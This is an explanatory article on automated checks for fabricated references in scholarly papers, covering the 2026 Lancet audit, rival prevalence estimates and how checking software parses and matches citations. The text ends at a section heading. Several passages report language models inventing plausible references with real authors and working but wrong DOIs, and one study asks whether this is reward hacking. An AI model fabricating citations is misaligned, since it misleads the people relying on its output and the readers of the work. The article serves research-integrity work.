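# Automated reference checks before publication, as proposed after the 2026 Lancet audit of fabricated citations

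## What the Lancet audit found and what its authors asked for

An automated reference check uses software to test whether the works a manuscript cites exist. In May 2026 a team led by Maxim Topaz, who studies artificial intelligence in health care at Columbia University, asked scientific publishers to run this check on every manuscript they receive, before outside experts review it. The team made the request because it had found references to works that do not exist in published papers. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026), a research letter in the medical journal The Lancet, reported 4,046 such references in 2,810 of 2,471,758 biomedical papers published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026.

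Topaz became interested in fabricated citations after submitting one himself. He told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that chatbots invent references and checked all of them, but an editor still found one that did not exist. Topaz then wondered how many such references get past editors and into print, which nobody had counted on a large scale.

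### What a reference asserts, and where to look it up

An author who cites a work asserts that it was published with the listed title, authors, journal and year, and that it supports the sentence citing it. An existence check tests the first assertion, and a claim check tests the second. The Lancet audit asked for existence checks.

The Lancet audit counts a reference as fabricated only if its claimed title matches no existing publication, whatever the cause. A fabricated reference produced by a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) is usually called a hallucinated reference. A reference to a real work with a wrong year, a shortened title or another work's identifier is only a reference error. Such errors are old and very common. The Lancet authors cite systematic reviews in which about one in four references in medical journals contained a mistake.

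An identifier is a code that points to one publication. The digital object identifier, or DOI, begins with "10." and is registered by publishers for articles, books and datasets in every field. The PMID is a number given to each record in PubMed, the United States National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature. Either code can be used to check whether a work exists, but a fabricated reference may pair a working code with an invented title. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, found that 35 of 176 references were fabricated. The model supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A check therefore has to compare the title in the reference with the title of the publication that the code points to.

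The Lancet team used four indexes that are common in this work. PubMed covers biomedicine. Its sister archive, PubMed Central, holds full texts, and the 2.5 million papers in the audit came from its open-access part. Most scholarly publishers register their DOIs with Crossref, which stores the title, authors and date that the publisher supplied. OpenAlex is a free catalogue of scholarly works in all fields, built largely from Crossref and other open sources. Google Scholar is a search engine that assembles its records by crawling the web, so it covers more works than the others but also includes more bad records. When papers cite a work that Google Scholar cannot find, it may create a bare entry for it, marked [CITATION]. The librarian Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, calls this practice dangerous because it can give an invented reference its own search result.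 A [CITATION] entry alone is evidence only that somebody cited the work.

### The count and the trend

The papers in the audit held 125,615,773 references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The team could check only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, and about one in 24,000 of those was fabricated. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, a statement from a partner in the project, puts the number of fabricated references at 4,046, which Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) misprints as 4,406.

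The rise in fabricated citations caused the alarm. The Lancet audit measured this rise in two ways, which press reports tend to conflate.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | The same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025, whole year | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | – |
| 2025, last quarter | – | – | 51.3 |
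| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

Measured by affected papers, the rise from 2023 to early 2026 is about tenfold. The twelvefold figure in the headlines comes from the last column, which counts references. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) confirms this in its caption to the curve, which it describes as the rate of fake citations per 10,000 papers. An increase from about 4 to 51.3 is nearly 13-fold, and one from about 4 to 56.9 is about 14-fold, so "more than twelvefold" fairly describes either. The reference count rose faster than the paper count because affected papers now contain more fabricated references on average. Dividing one column by the other gives roughly 1.1 per affected paper in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026.

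The paper count is more useful to an editor. At the early 2026 rate, a journal that publishes 300 papers a year would publish about one with a fabricated reference. That rate is based on seven weeks of data and covers papers that had already passed whatever checks their journals ran.

Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 (91%) had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. The worst example in the letter is a 2025 paper in an open-access cancer journal on surgical techniques for diverting urine after bladder operations. Of the 30 references that the team could check, 18 were fabricated. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, quotes the team as saying that each fabricated reference was "tailored to the paper's narrow surgical topic", named real urologists as its authors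 and was dated 2023 or 2024. A reviewer who knew the field would have recognised the names, which could have made the references seem genuine.

Review articles, which summarise earlier research and report no new experiment, had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000, 57% higher than the 10.6 for other papers. These figures are almost certainly rates of papers with fabricated references, though some accounts present them as numbers of fabricated references. If those accounts were right, reviews would have to make up about 95% of the sample to match the audit's overall rate of 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The overall rate of affected papers was 11.4 per 10,000, which would put reviews at a believable 13% of the sample.

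Topaz suggested two reasons why reviews contain fabricated references more often than other papers do. Reviews have longer reference lists, and researchers turn to AI most often to summarise literature. Longer lists alone could explain the gap. If a typical review cites somewhat more than 1.5 times as many works as another paper, it will be about 57% more likely to contain a fabricated reference, even if each reference is no more likely to be fabricated. Whatever the cause, the consequences are worse in reviews, because systematic reviews draw on the earlier literature and people who write clinical guidelines draw on systematic reviews.

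### How good a count it is

The program flags a reference when it cannot find a match and a person needs to look. Three numbers describe the quality of any such check. Precision is the share of flagged references that are fabricated or faulty. Recall is the share of fabricated or faulty references that the program flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound references that it flags.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be low even when the false-alarm rate, the share of sound references wrongly flagged, is also low. If a program wrongly flagged only one sound reference in 10,000, it would produce about 9,700 false flags over 97.1 million references, more than twice the number of fabricated references in the audit's final list. Its precision would then be below one third. Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in the project. His team filtered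 its flags in several layers, including a pass by a language model, and had independent human reviewers check the results.

The team reports a precision of 91%. If that holds across the whole list, about 360 of the 4,046 references are not fabricated, which would barely change the trend. The team did not estimate recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references the program missed among those it checked. Those missed references, along with any fabricated ones that were not checked because they lack a PubMed identifier, push the true number up.

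Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious. She told Retraction Watch that although the authors had validated their approach on 500 records, "we are lacking considerable details about the methods". Her complaint about the three-page letter is reasonable, but it casts more doubt on the exact level of fabricated citations than on the rise, because a constant error in the program would inflate the figures for both 2023 and 2026.

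### Where the fabricated references come from

The audit could not establish why the fabricated citations appeared, but it names three possible causes: uncritical use of AI writing tools, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or shoddy manuscripts to people who need publications.

One reason to suspect AI is the way language models write references. A model is trained to produce likely text, and without a search tool it writes a reference the same way it writes any other sentence. It can reproduce the details of a famous paper because that paper appears in so many reference lists. For an obscure paper it has only fragments, and it fills in the rest with a likely title and likely names. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this idea, using a paper's citation count to estimate how well a model had memorized it, and found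 that details of similar papers got mixed up. The GPT-4o experiment is consistent with this explanation. The model fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, which is heavily studied, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models learn to guess because training and testing reward a confident guess over an honest "don't know". This could explain why a model fails to admit that it has no reference to offer, which poor memory does not explain. Naboulsi took up the argument in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), putting 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained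 models but not in the base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi does not claim to have proved that the rewards cause fabrication. A model that has simply learned to follow instructions would also produce references on request, whether or not it had any.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. In a follow-up to the audit, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. Overall, 55.4% of the answers were fabricated. Rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined to answer about half the time, to 98.4%. The rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%. By contrast, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report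 by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never invented references.

Of the 69 passages in the follow-up, 50 had carried a fabricated reference in print. When the models fabricated a reference for the same passage, they hardly ever came up with the same one. A blacklist of known fabrications would therefore catch little, so a checker has to look up every reference.

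All this shows that language models can produce such references in quantity, but the main evidence that they produced the ones in the audit is timing. The curve stayed flat through 2023 and rose sharply in mid-2024. The Lancet authors argue that models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, that a paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, and that papers written with AI help would therefore reach PubMed Central from mid-2024. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 200 days after that is June 2023. The lag leads to mid-2024 only if biomedical authors started using the tools in large numbers towards the end of 2023. That is quite plausible, but the audit did not measure it.

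Other causes surely account for some of the total. The team found two authors at the core of 11 papers that one surgical journal published in 2025. Together the papers had 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. This pattern fits a paper mill, though a paper mill can also use a chatbot. The team adds that changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes may have contributed. Some invented references also predate ChatGPT. Tay traced one non-existent work back to citing papers dated 2019 and 2021.

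Topaz suspects carelessness in most cases. He told Retraction Watch that many of the papers with one or two fabricated references "are likely honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools without verifying the output". An existence check works the same way whether the error was careless or deliberate, so an editor cannot infer intent from a flag.

### The four proposals

To publish a biomedical paper, an author uploads the manuscript to a journal's submission system, and staff check that it is complete and run screening software on it. An editor then rejects it or sends it to peer review, in which a few outside experts, usually unpaid, judge the work. Most papers that survive go back to the author for revision at least once. After acceptance, copy-editors and typesetters prepare the text and link its references to their online records. The journal publishes the paper, and indexes such as PubMed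 add a record. If a problem is found after that, the journal can publish a correction or retract the paper, which means formally withdrawing it.

The Lancet authors made four proposals, the first for the beginning of this path and the others for its end:

1. Publishers should build automated reference verification into their submission systems, so that it runs before peer review begins.
2. Indexing services should add integrity information to their records, so that a warning about a paper's references travels with the paper.
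3. Publishers should screen what they have already published, and correct or retract papers whose conclusions depend on fabricated references. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had seen no action from their publisher.
4. The major research-integrity databases, which record retractions and the reasons for them, should make fabricated references a category of their own, so that others can track them.

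If a quarter of references in medical journals contain errors, peer reviewers are evidently not looking them up, and a well-made fabrication is harder to spot than a wrong page number. This is one argument for checking references before peer review. Another is that an early check saves reviewers from reading a manuscript that the editor may have to send back. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of The Lancet, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that automated screening of new submissions can pick out references that existing databases do not confirm, and that editors make further checks later.

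In a commentary that The Lancet printed beside the letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of the medical journals JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, instead emphasized authors' responsibility for the entire content of a manuscript, "including the references". The two positions are compatible, but Topaz's own mishap suggests that an author's diligence may not be enough, since he knew the danger and looked for it but still missed it.

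When 林 asked which proposal was most urgent, Topaz chose the first. In his view, the technology is ready, and the obstacles are money and publishers' reluctance to change long-established routines. He expected cleaning up published papers to be the hardest. Screening millions of them would be expensive, no institution is willing to do it all, and researchers and publishers have little incentive to reopen them.

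## How common fabricated references are in published and submitted papers

An automated check's value and the work it creates for editors both depend on how many fabricated references it will encounter. Estimates for published papers vary widely. The Lancet audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about 0.004%. A team based mainly at Cornell and Berkeley used a different method on the same archive, PubMed Central, and estimated 0.27% for August 2025, about 65 times as high. The audit's better-known figure probably leaves out most of the references that should concern editors.

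### The audit's validation

Topaz and colleagues estimated their precision at 91% from 500 entries, which three reviewers judged independently and blind. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 88% to 93%.

The reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The letter describes this as agreement in about seven of every ten cases, which is misleading because kappa is not a share of cases. If the reviewers called about 91% of the entries fabricated, any two of them would agree 84% of the time by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.71 would mean that they actually agreed about 95% of the time. That is good agreement, but it also means that careful people who look up the same reference sometimes disagree about whether the work exists.

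The lack of a recall estimate is a bigger gap. The team could have measured recall by planting known fabrications among real references and counting how many the program caught. Flemyng, the Cochrane integrity head who complained about missing details, also told Retraction Watch that confidence in the findings depends less on the headline number than on how the team designed and validated its AI system and corrected its errors. The letter addresses that concern reasonably well for precision but does not address it for recall.

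Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, had a different objection. He called the analysis "simplistic" because it gives every fabricated reference the same weight, whether the reference supplies data for a review's conclusions or only adds background to an opening paragraph. He is right that the count is a poor measure of harm, but that doesn't undermine the count itself. A program that checks for non-existent works has to look for both kinds of reference.

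### How an invented article gets a PMID

The audit's program fetched the record for each reference's PMID and compared it with the details in the citing paper. Only mismatches went on to the later filters and the search in four indexes. The program skipped the 23% of references (about 28.5 million) that had no PMID. Topaz and colleagues describe these as mostly websites, books and grey literature (reports and similar documents from outside commercial and academic publishing).

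That is surely true of most of them. But PubMed assigns PMIDs only to works it indexes, so an invented article has no PMID. It could enter the audit only by carrying the PMID of a real article.

This can happen because software often adds the PMIDs after the author has finished. Edifix, a program that edits reference lists, looks for a PubMed record with a similar journal, volume, issue, page and date. It accepts a match with a wrong title or wrong authors if most of the other details match exactly. The Batch Citation Matcher from the National Library of Medicine (NLM) finds a PMID from the journal, year, volume, first page and author, without using the title. Online journal publishers are its main users, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed Batch Citation Matcher* (2009).

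PubMed Central adds its own links to articles. In a handbook that is now partly out of date, NCBI (2013), which runs the archive, described software that searches articles for references to PubMed papers and confirms that each linked paper exists. The linked paper may still not be the work the author named, and the archive does not correct publishers' text.

For example, an invented reference printed by Nature lists an article on single-session interventions for mental health in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, pages 351 to 378. If a real article starts on page 351 of that volume, the software may attach that article's PMID, and the audit's program would then detect that the titles differ. If no article starts there, the software will probably find no match, and the audit would not check the reference. So the audit could catch an invented article mainly when its made-up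 volume and page number happened to match a real article's, or when the author or a chatbot had supplied a working PMID.

A reader who commented on the Retraction Watch report suspected the same mechanism and looked for fabrications beyond the audit by searching reference lists for works supposedly written by both a "J. Doe" and a "J. Smith". The search found more than 300 suspicious articles. One, a 2025 paper in a materials science journal, had at least nine references that the reader judged to be invented, with DOIs that led nowhere. The audit did not cover this paper because PubMed does not index the journal.

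Even a low rate of fabrication among the skipped references would change the total. If one in 1,000 were fabricated, that would add 28,500, seven times the number the audit found. The rise over time is less affected, because it depends only on a fairly steady share of fabricated references being matched to a PMID, though that share may have changed. If newer language models imitate volume and page numbers better, more of their fabricated references would match real articles, and the audit would exaggerate the rise.

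### A count that does not need identifiers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided the problem by searching for titles. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and three preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review. The servers were arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law).

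The team first looked up each title in a combined copy of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another free index of research. Two titles matched if they differed by at most three characters, if the longer one began or ended with the shorter, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of their combined length. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to news stories, reports and other non-academic sources and re-extracted badly parsed titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the team searched for the remaining references in Google Scholar.

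Many of the references that still had no match were real, so Zhao and colleagues did not try to label individual references as hallucinated. Some references had always gone unmatched because indexes are incomplete and software misreads reference lists, and this rate was fairly stable until late 2022. For each later month, the team estimated how much the probability of a reference going unmatched had risen since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, after adjusting for differences between the journals and other venues cited. They treated this increase as the share of references that were hallucinated, and multiplied it by the number of references in that month to get a count.

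| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |

The estimate for PubMed Central in that one month is twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years. The estimated total for the four collections in 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references. This is partly a forecast, because the data stopped in August and the team extended a growth curve to December. The team also examined a random tenth of the PubMed Central papers and scaled up the result.

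The two studies' estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The audit's 0.004% is an average over a period that began in 2023, when fabricated references were still rare. In the last quarter of 2025 it found 51.3 per 10,000 papers, and its papers had about 39 checkable references each, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated. The choice of period therefore accounts for a factor of about three, and the remaining factor of about 20 must come from the methods. If both counts are roughly right, only about one in 20 of the hallucinated references in PubMed Central carried a mismatched PMID and passed the audit's filters, which is quite believable given how an invented article gets a PMID.

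Zhao and colleagues may also have overcounted fabricated references. Their method assumes that only language models raised the unmatched rate after 2022. But a model may also garble the title of a real paper, and a garbled title can fail the matching rules. The Lancet letter gives the example of a real article on depression and anxiety in people with intellectual disabilities, cited under a much shorter title. The audit's filters would classify that as a reference error, but a title search could leave it unmatched. Authors also shortened titles before ChatGPT, so the baseline accounts for some of these cases, but it would not account for an increase in them.

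*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes a manual check in which eight students searched the internet, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. In all four, the share they judged non-existent matched the statistical estimate within the margin of error. With 100 references, that margin is wide, around ten percentage points either way, but it is too narrow for garbled titles to explain most of the rise.

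Several of the team's other choices push the estimate down. They dropped references without a title, which were 18.2% of the data. In PubMed Central, they also dropped references to journals that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This removed false alarms from small non-English journals, but it would also remove references to any journal a chatbot had made up. They also accepted a work as real if at least three Google Scholar records cited it, so an invented work would pass if enough authors had copied the reference. I expect these omissions to matter more than the garbled titles, though nobody has measured either.

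In all four collections, hallucinated references began to rise steeply in mid-2024. The Lancet audit attributed that timing to the months it takes a journal to publish a paper, but preprint servers usually post papers within days, so publication lag cannot fully explain it. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the cause was the spread around then of AI search tools and research assistants, which supply citations automatically. Their analysis of arXiv abstracts with a detector of AI-written text is better evidence of AI's role than the timing alone. Fields with more AI writing had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more AI writing.

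Hallucinated references were spread thinly across papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references went unmatched grew by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half did grew by only 0.018 points. Journals therefore cannot rely on spotting the occasional reference list that is obviously absurd. Prestige does not offer much protection either. The lowest tenth of journals by citation impact had markedly higher rates and the highest tenth had markedly lower ones, but rates in between ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabrications in his audit were concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers. One publisher, which he would not name, had a rate more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals.

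### The Nature and Grounded AI analysis

For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Nature's news team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checks to publishers, to estimate the share of papers with fabricated references (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). The company randomly selected more than 4,000 publications from 2025, in equal numbers per month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The sample covered all subjects and included book chapters and conference papers.

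Grounded AI's tool, Veracity, compared each reference with scholarly databases and the web. The company then scored each publication's risk by how many references had major problems and how closely those problems resembled AI errors. To learn what such errors look like, it had two AI models write 20,000 synthetic papers. Nature's journalists manually checked the doubtful references in the 100 highest-scoring publications by following the link or DOI and searching the web and the cited journal's archives. In 65 of the publications, at least one reference seemed to cite a work that doesn't exist. In 22, the works were genuine. The other 13 cases remained unclear, some because the cited articles had supposedly appeared in regional journals in other languages.

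Sixty-five in 4,000 is 1.6%. Applying that rate to the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 gives the article's figure of more than 110,000 with invalid references. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 90,000 to 145,000. The sample also doesn't represent all seven million, because it gives equal weight to five big publishers and leaves out thousands of smaller ones, which have less money for checking. The analysis has no baseline from before language models, so a few of the 65 may be human errors. However, the journalists checked only 100 publications by hand, and the tool had marked a few hundred more as carrying some risk, so 1.6% is closer to a minimum for these publishers than to a best estimate.

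That rate is still about seven times the Lancet audit's rate for 2025, which was one paper in 458. Smaller studies in computing, where AI use is heavy, give similar or higher figures. Naddaf and Quill cite an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three conferences, in which the share with a potentially hallucinated reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) report hallucinated references in 2.3% of the 2026 papers from a computing education conference, with every case verified by hand. They found 17 such references, up from three the year before.

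These studies define fabricated references slightly differently. Denny and colleagues include references with a real title but invented authors, and *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also includes those with substantial mismatches in the author list. Neither kind would count as fabricated in the Lancet audit, because the title exists.

The estimate that about 2% of papers contain a fabricated reference may be too low. Papers in the PubMed Central sample cite 51 works on average, so if 0.27% of references were hallucinated, there would be about 14 per 100 papers. If only two of those papers were affected, they would average seven each, but Zhao and colleagues found hallucinated references spread thinly across papers. Either their rate is too high or more papers are affected. At Nature's rate, a journal that publishes 300 papers a year would print about five with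 a fabricated reference, compared with one at the audit's early 2026 rate.

### Submitted manuscripts

A check before peer review covers the manuscripts that journals will later reject as well as those they will publish, and the little evidence available suggests that fabricated references are much more common in the rejected ones. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses the plagiarism detector iThenticate to find references that only partly match published bibliographies, then looks up the suspicious ones herself. The figure comes from one journal in one month, but a high rate in political science is consistent with the high rate on SSRN.

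An in-house tool at the publisher Frontiers flags potential reference problems in around 5% of manuscripts. This figure is hard to compare with Johnston's 25%, which counts manuscripts she rejected after looking at them. The Frontiers figure includes references to irrelevant or retracted work, and Elena Vicario, the publisher's head of research integrity, said that not all flagged references turn out to be a real problem.

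Grounded AI has run the same tool on submissions and published work, and its chief executive, Joe Shockman, said that it flags about ten times as many potentially problematic citations in submissions. Naddaf and Quill take this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion of them before publication. They may be right, but the flagged citations are not confirmed fabrications, and the publishers in the company's pilot programmes may not be typical. Journals also reject many manuscripts for other reasons, along with any fabricated references they contain.

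Data from Zhao and colleagues favour this last explanation. They obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, although the moderators do not systematically check references and often judge by the title and abstract. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into PubMed Central, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the journal version. So when a journal accepts a paper, review and copy-editing seldom remove its fabricated references. Rejection keeps them out of that journal only, since the authors can send the same manuscript to another.

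A journal that receives 1,000 manuscripts a year would have about 50 that need a person's attention at the Frontiers rate, and would reject 250 at Johnston's. Where a journal falls in that range depends partly on who writes for it. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in papers by single authors and small teams. Senior authors on affected papers had also published less before 2023 than those on comparable papers, by 27% in PubMed Central and 73% on SSRN. Social science journals that attract many newcomers should plan for the upper end. So should computing journals, since a checker flagged citations in around 1,000 manuscripts submitted to one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2026.

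## How a program checks a reference list

A checking program reads the references in a manuscript, looks for each cited work in databases of publications, and flags any reference it cannot match. Each step can make a real reference look invented or let an invented one through.

Nature printed an example of an invented reference, a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health attributed to Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Naddaf and Quill point out that it looks plausible. Schleider has published research on such interventions for teenagers, and the other two have published papers with Schleider. The title reuses words from their real titles, and the DOI begins like the journal's genuine ones but doesn't resolve.

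The other case comes from the Lancet audit. A paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", but a real article on that subject has a much longer title, beginning "Depression and anxiety symptoms during the transition to early adulthood" and ending "for people with intellectual disabilities". A good checker should flag the Schleider article and record the depression title as a reference error.

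Topaz and colleagues put their references through six steps:

1. The program extracted the references from each paper's file and kept those with a PMID.
2. It fetched the record for each PMID from PubMed and Crossref and scored how closely the record matched the reference.
3. It discarded mismatches that came from faults in reading the file.
4. A language model discarded mismatches that were only differences of format, such as informally shortened titles.
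5. The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
6. It classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work, and as a reference error if one of them did but the PMID was wrong.

A journal's checker has mostly the same parts, but it usually has to search the databases earlier because authors rarely include PMIDs in their manuscripts.

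### Reading the list

The audit's first step was easy because PubMed Central stores papers as XML, a text format in which labels mark where each title, author name and year begins and ends. Most authors submit a Word file or a PDF, which has no such labels. PDFs are harder to process than Word files because they mainly record where each character sits on the page.

The free checker described in *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) finds the reference section of a PDF and rejoins entries that a line or page break has split. A small trained model then assigns each word of an entry to one of 18 fields, such as title, author, journal or date. Fixed rules would not work well because citation styles vary too much and authors leave fields out.

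If a program misreads the references, its later checks can be wrong too. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original program had read the references from PDFs. When İlter read the same lists from the papers' source files, only 13 of about 9,000 references, or 0.14%, were fabricated.

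The PDFs caused several kinds of errors. Sometimes the conversion to text dropped the space after a DOI, so the program read the next words as part of the DOI, the lookup failed, and the program counted the reference as a hallucination. It also seems to have mistaken pieces of tables and captions for references, and it extracted no references at all from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 references it labelled non-existent was fabricated. Nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers it had failed to read.

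A journal that accepts LaTeX, the typesetting format common in mathematics and computing, can avoid most of this by reading the bibliography from the source file. Other journals should at least compare the number of references the program extracted with the number in the manuscript. If the program found 31 and the manuscript lists 48, the result is unreliable.

Some checkers use a large language model to split references into fields. This works better on untidy lists but can introduce errors. Russinovich, in the documentation for *RefChecker*, another free checker, recommends this method but warns that GPT-4o may hallucinate DOIs, so the checker could attach an invented DOI to a genuine reference. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, found a milder problem in a checker on the website AtomGPT. Its language model may split the same reference differently on two runs,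 which sometimes changes the verdict. Such checkers should therefore show the editor each reference exactly as the author wrote it, next to the extracted fields.

### Looking up the identifier

If a reference has a DOI, the program looks it up in the DOI system. If the DOI is registered, the program retrieves the registered title and compares it with the cited one. If the titles match, the cited work almost certainly exists, and the program can usually move on to the next reference.

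The Schleider article's DOI fails this test because nobody has registered it. That is suspicious, but many real works also appear with bad DOIs. In the GPT-4o experiment, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 135 references to real works included a DOI, and 51 of those DOIs were wrong or dead. Authors who use a chatbot to format a sound reference list may end up with dead DOIs. Publishers can also cause the problem, as when the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery displays some unregistered codes beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs. A program should therefore record the failure and continue to a title search.

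A DOI that leads to a different work is just as ambiguous, because authors sometimes attach the wrong code to a real article.

The depression article in the audit had a PMID, which presumably led to the right record. The program then had to determine whether the short title in the reference and the long one in the record belonged to the same article.

### Scoring the match

Programs can't demand identical titles, because authors make typing errors and databases differ in punctuation and spelling. They calculate a similarity score instead. A common one starts from the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. A change can add, delete or replace a character. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, a description of a free web-based checker, gives the formula:

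similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

Suppose a manuscript cites "Sleep and memroy", and the database has "Sleep and memory". Replacing two letters corrects the error, and the title is 16 characters long, counting spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 2/16, or 87.5%. A program with an 85% threshold accepts the match, while one with a 90% threshold flags it.

A higher threshold therefore produces more false flags, because more mistyped and shortened titles fall below it, while a lower one lets through more invented titles that resemble real ones. No threshold can get every case right. "Sleep and memory in nurses" and "Sleep and memory in horses" are different studies, but their titles are 92% similar because only two of 26 characters differ. The depression article's cited and real titles refer to the same study, but the cited title has 46 characters and the real one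 has 114, so at least 68 changes are needed and the similarity cannot exceed 40%. A threshold low enough to accept it would also accept almost any invented title in the same field.

Better programs therefore check more than the overall score. İlter's program accepts a match at 85%, but only if every important word of five or more letters in the cited title has a close counterpart in the real one. This rule should distinguish the title about nurses from the one about horses. If a real title contains a colon, the program also compares the cited title with each part separately, so a missing subtitle does not cause a false flag. Neither rule helps with the depression title, which the citing author reworded.

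Authors and journals provide further evidence. The AtomGPT checker that Neralla and colleagues tested scores the title, authors and journal separately, from 0 to 100, and combines them:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The checker labels a reference "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60. The depression article scores at most 24 + 25 + 15 = 64 if its authors and journal are correct, which makes it "partial". If the closest real article to the invented Schleider one has the same three authors and a title that is 60% similar, but appeared in a different journal, the invented article gets no points for the journal and scores 36 + 25 = 61. It would then get the same "partial" label as a real article whose title was cited carelessly.

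The author score usually does better than this. Neralla and colleagues ran the checker on 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The titles often closely resembled real ones, but the listed authors revealed the fabrications because they matched no real paper with that title. Journal names helped little. The Schleider article is harder to catch because its authors have worked together.

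### Searching by title

If the identifier is missing or inconclusive, the program searches for the work in several databases, because any one of them may lack a real work. The audit searched about 37 million records in PubMed, more than 160 million DOIs in Crossref and more than 250 million works in OpenAlex, along with Google Scholar. According to Abbonato, Crossref may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications. Semantic Scholar is strong in biomedicine and computing, and OpenAlex has the broadest coverage but less consistent records.

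Even a search for a real, well-indexed work can fail. A commenter on the Retraction Watch report tried The Lancet's Google Scholar links for the ten references in the audit letter, and two of the links returned no articles.

The program can search for the title alone or for the whole reference. Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time* compared the organisation's older matching method with one that puts the whole reference into a search engine. The search-based method found 94.6% of the right DOIs, compared with 86.9% for the older method, but it also returned slightly more wrong ones. Searching for the whole reference should help with references like the depression article. The shortened title may not bring up the real one, but the authors, journal and year probably will. Once it has a candidate, the program should compare only the titles. İlter added this rule because otherwise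 the name of a conference in the reference could match the title of that conference's proceedings.

A search for the Schleider article will return real papers by the same authors on similar subjects, but none with that title. Database checks can show only that the DOI is dead and that no database has a matching record.

### Identifier first or title first

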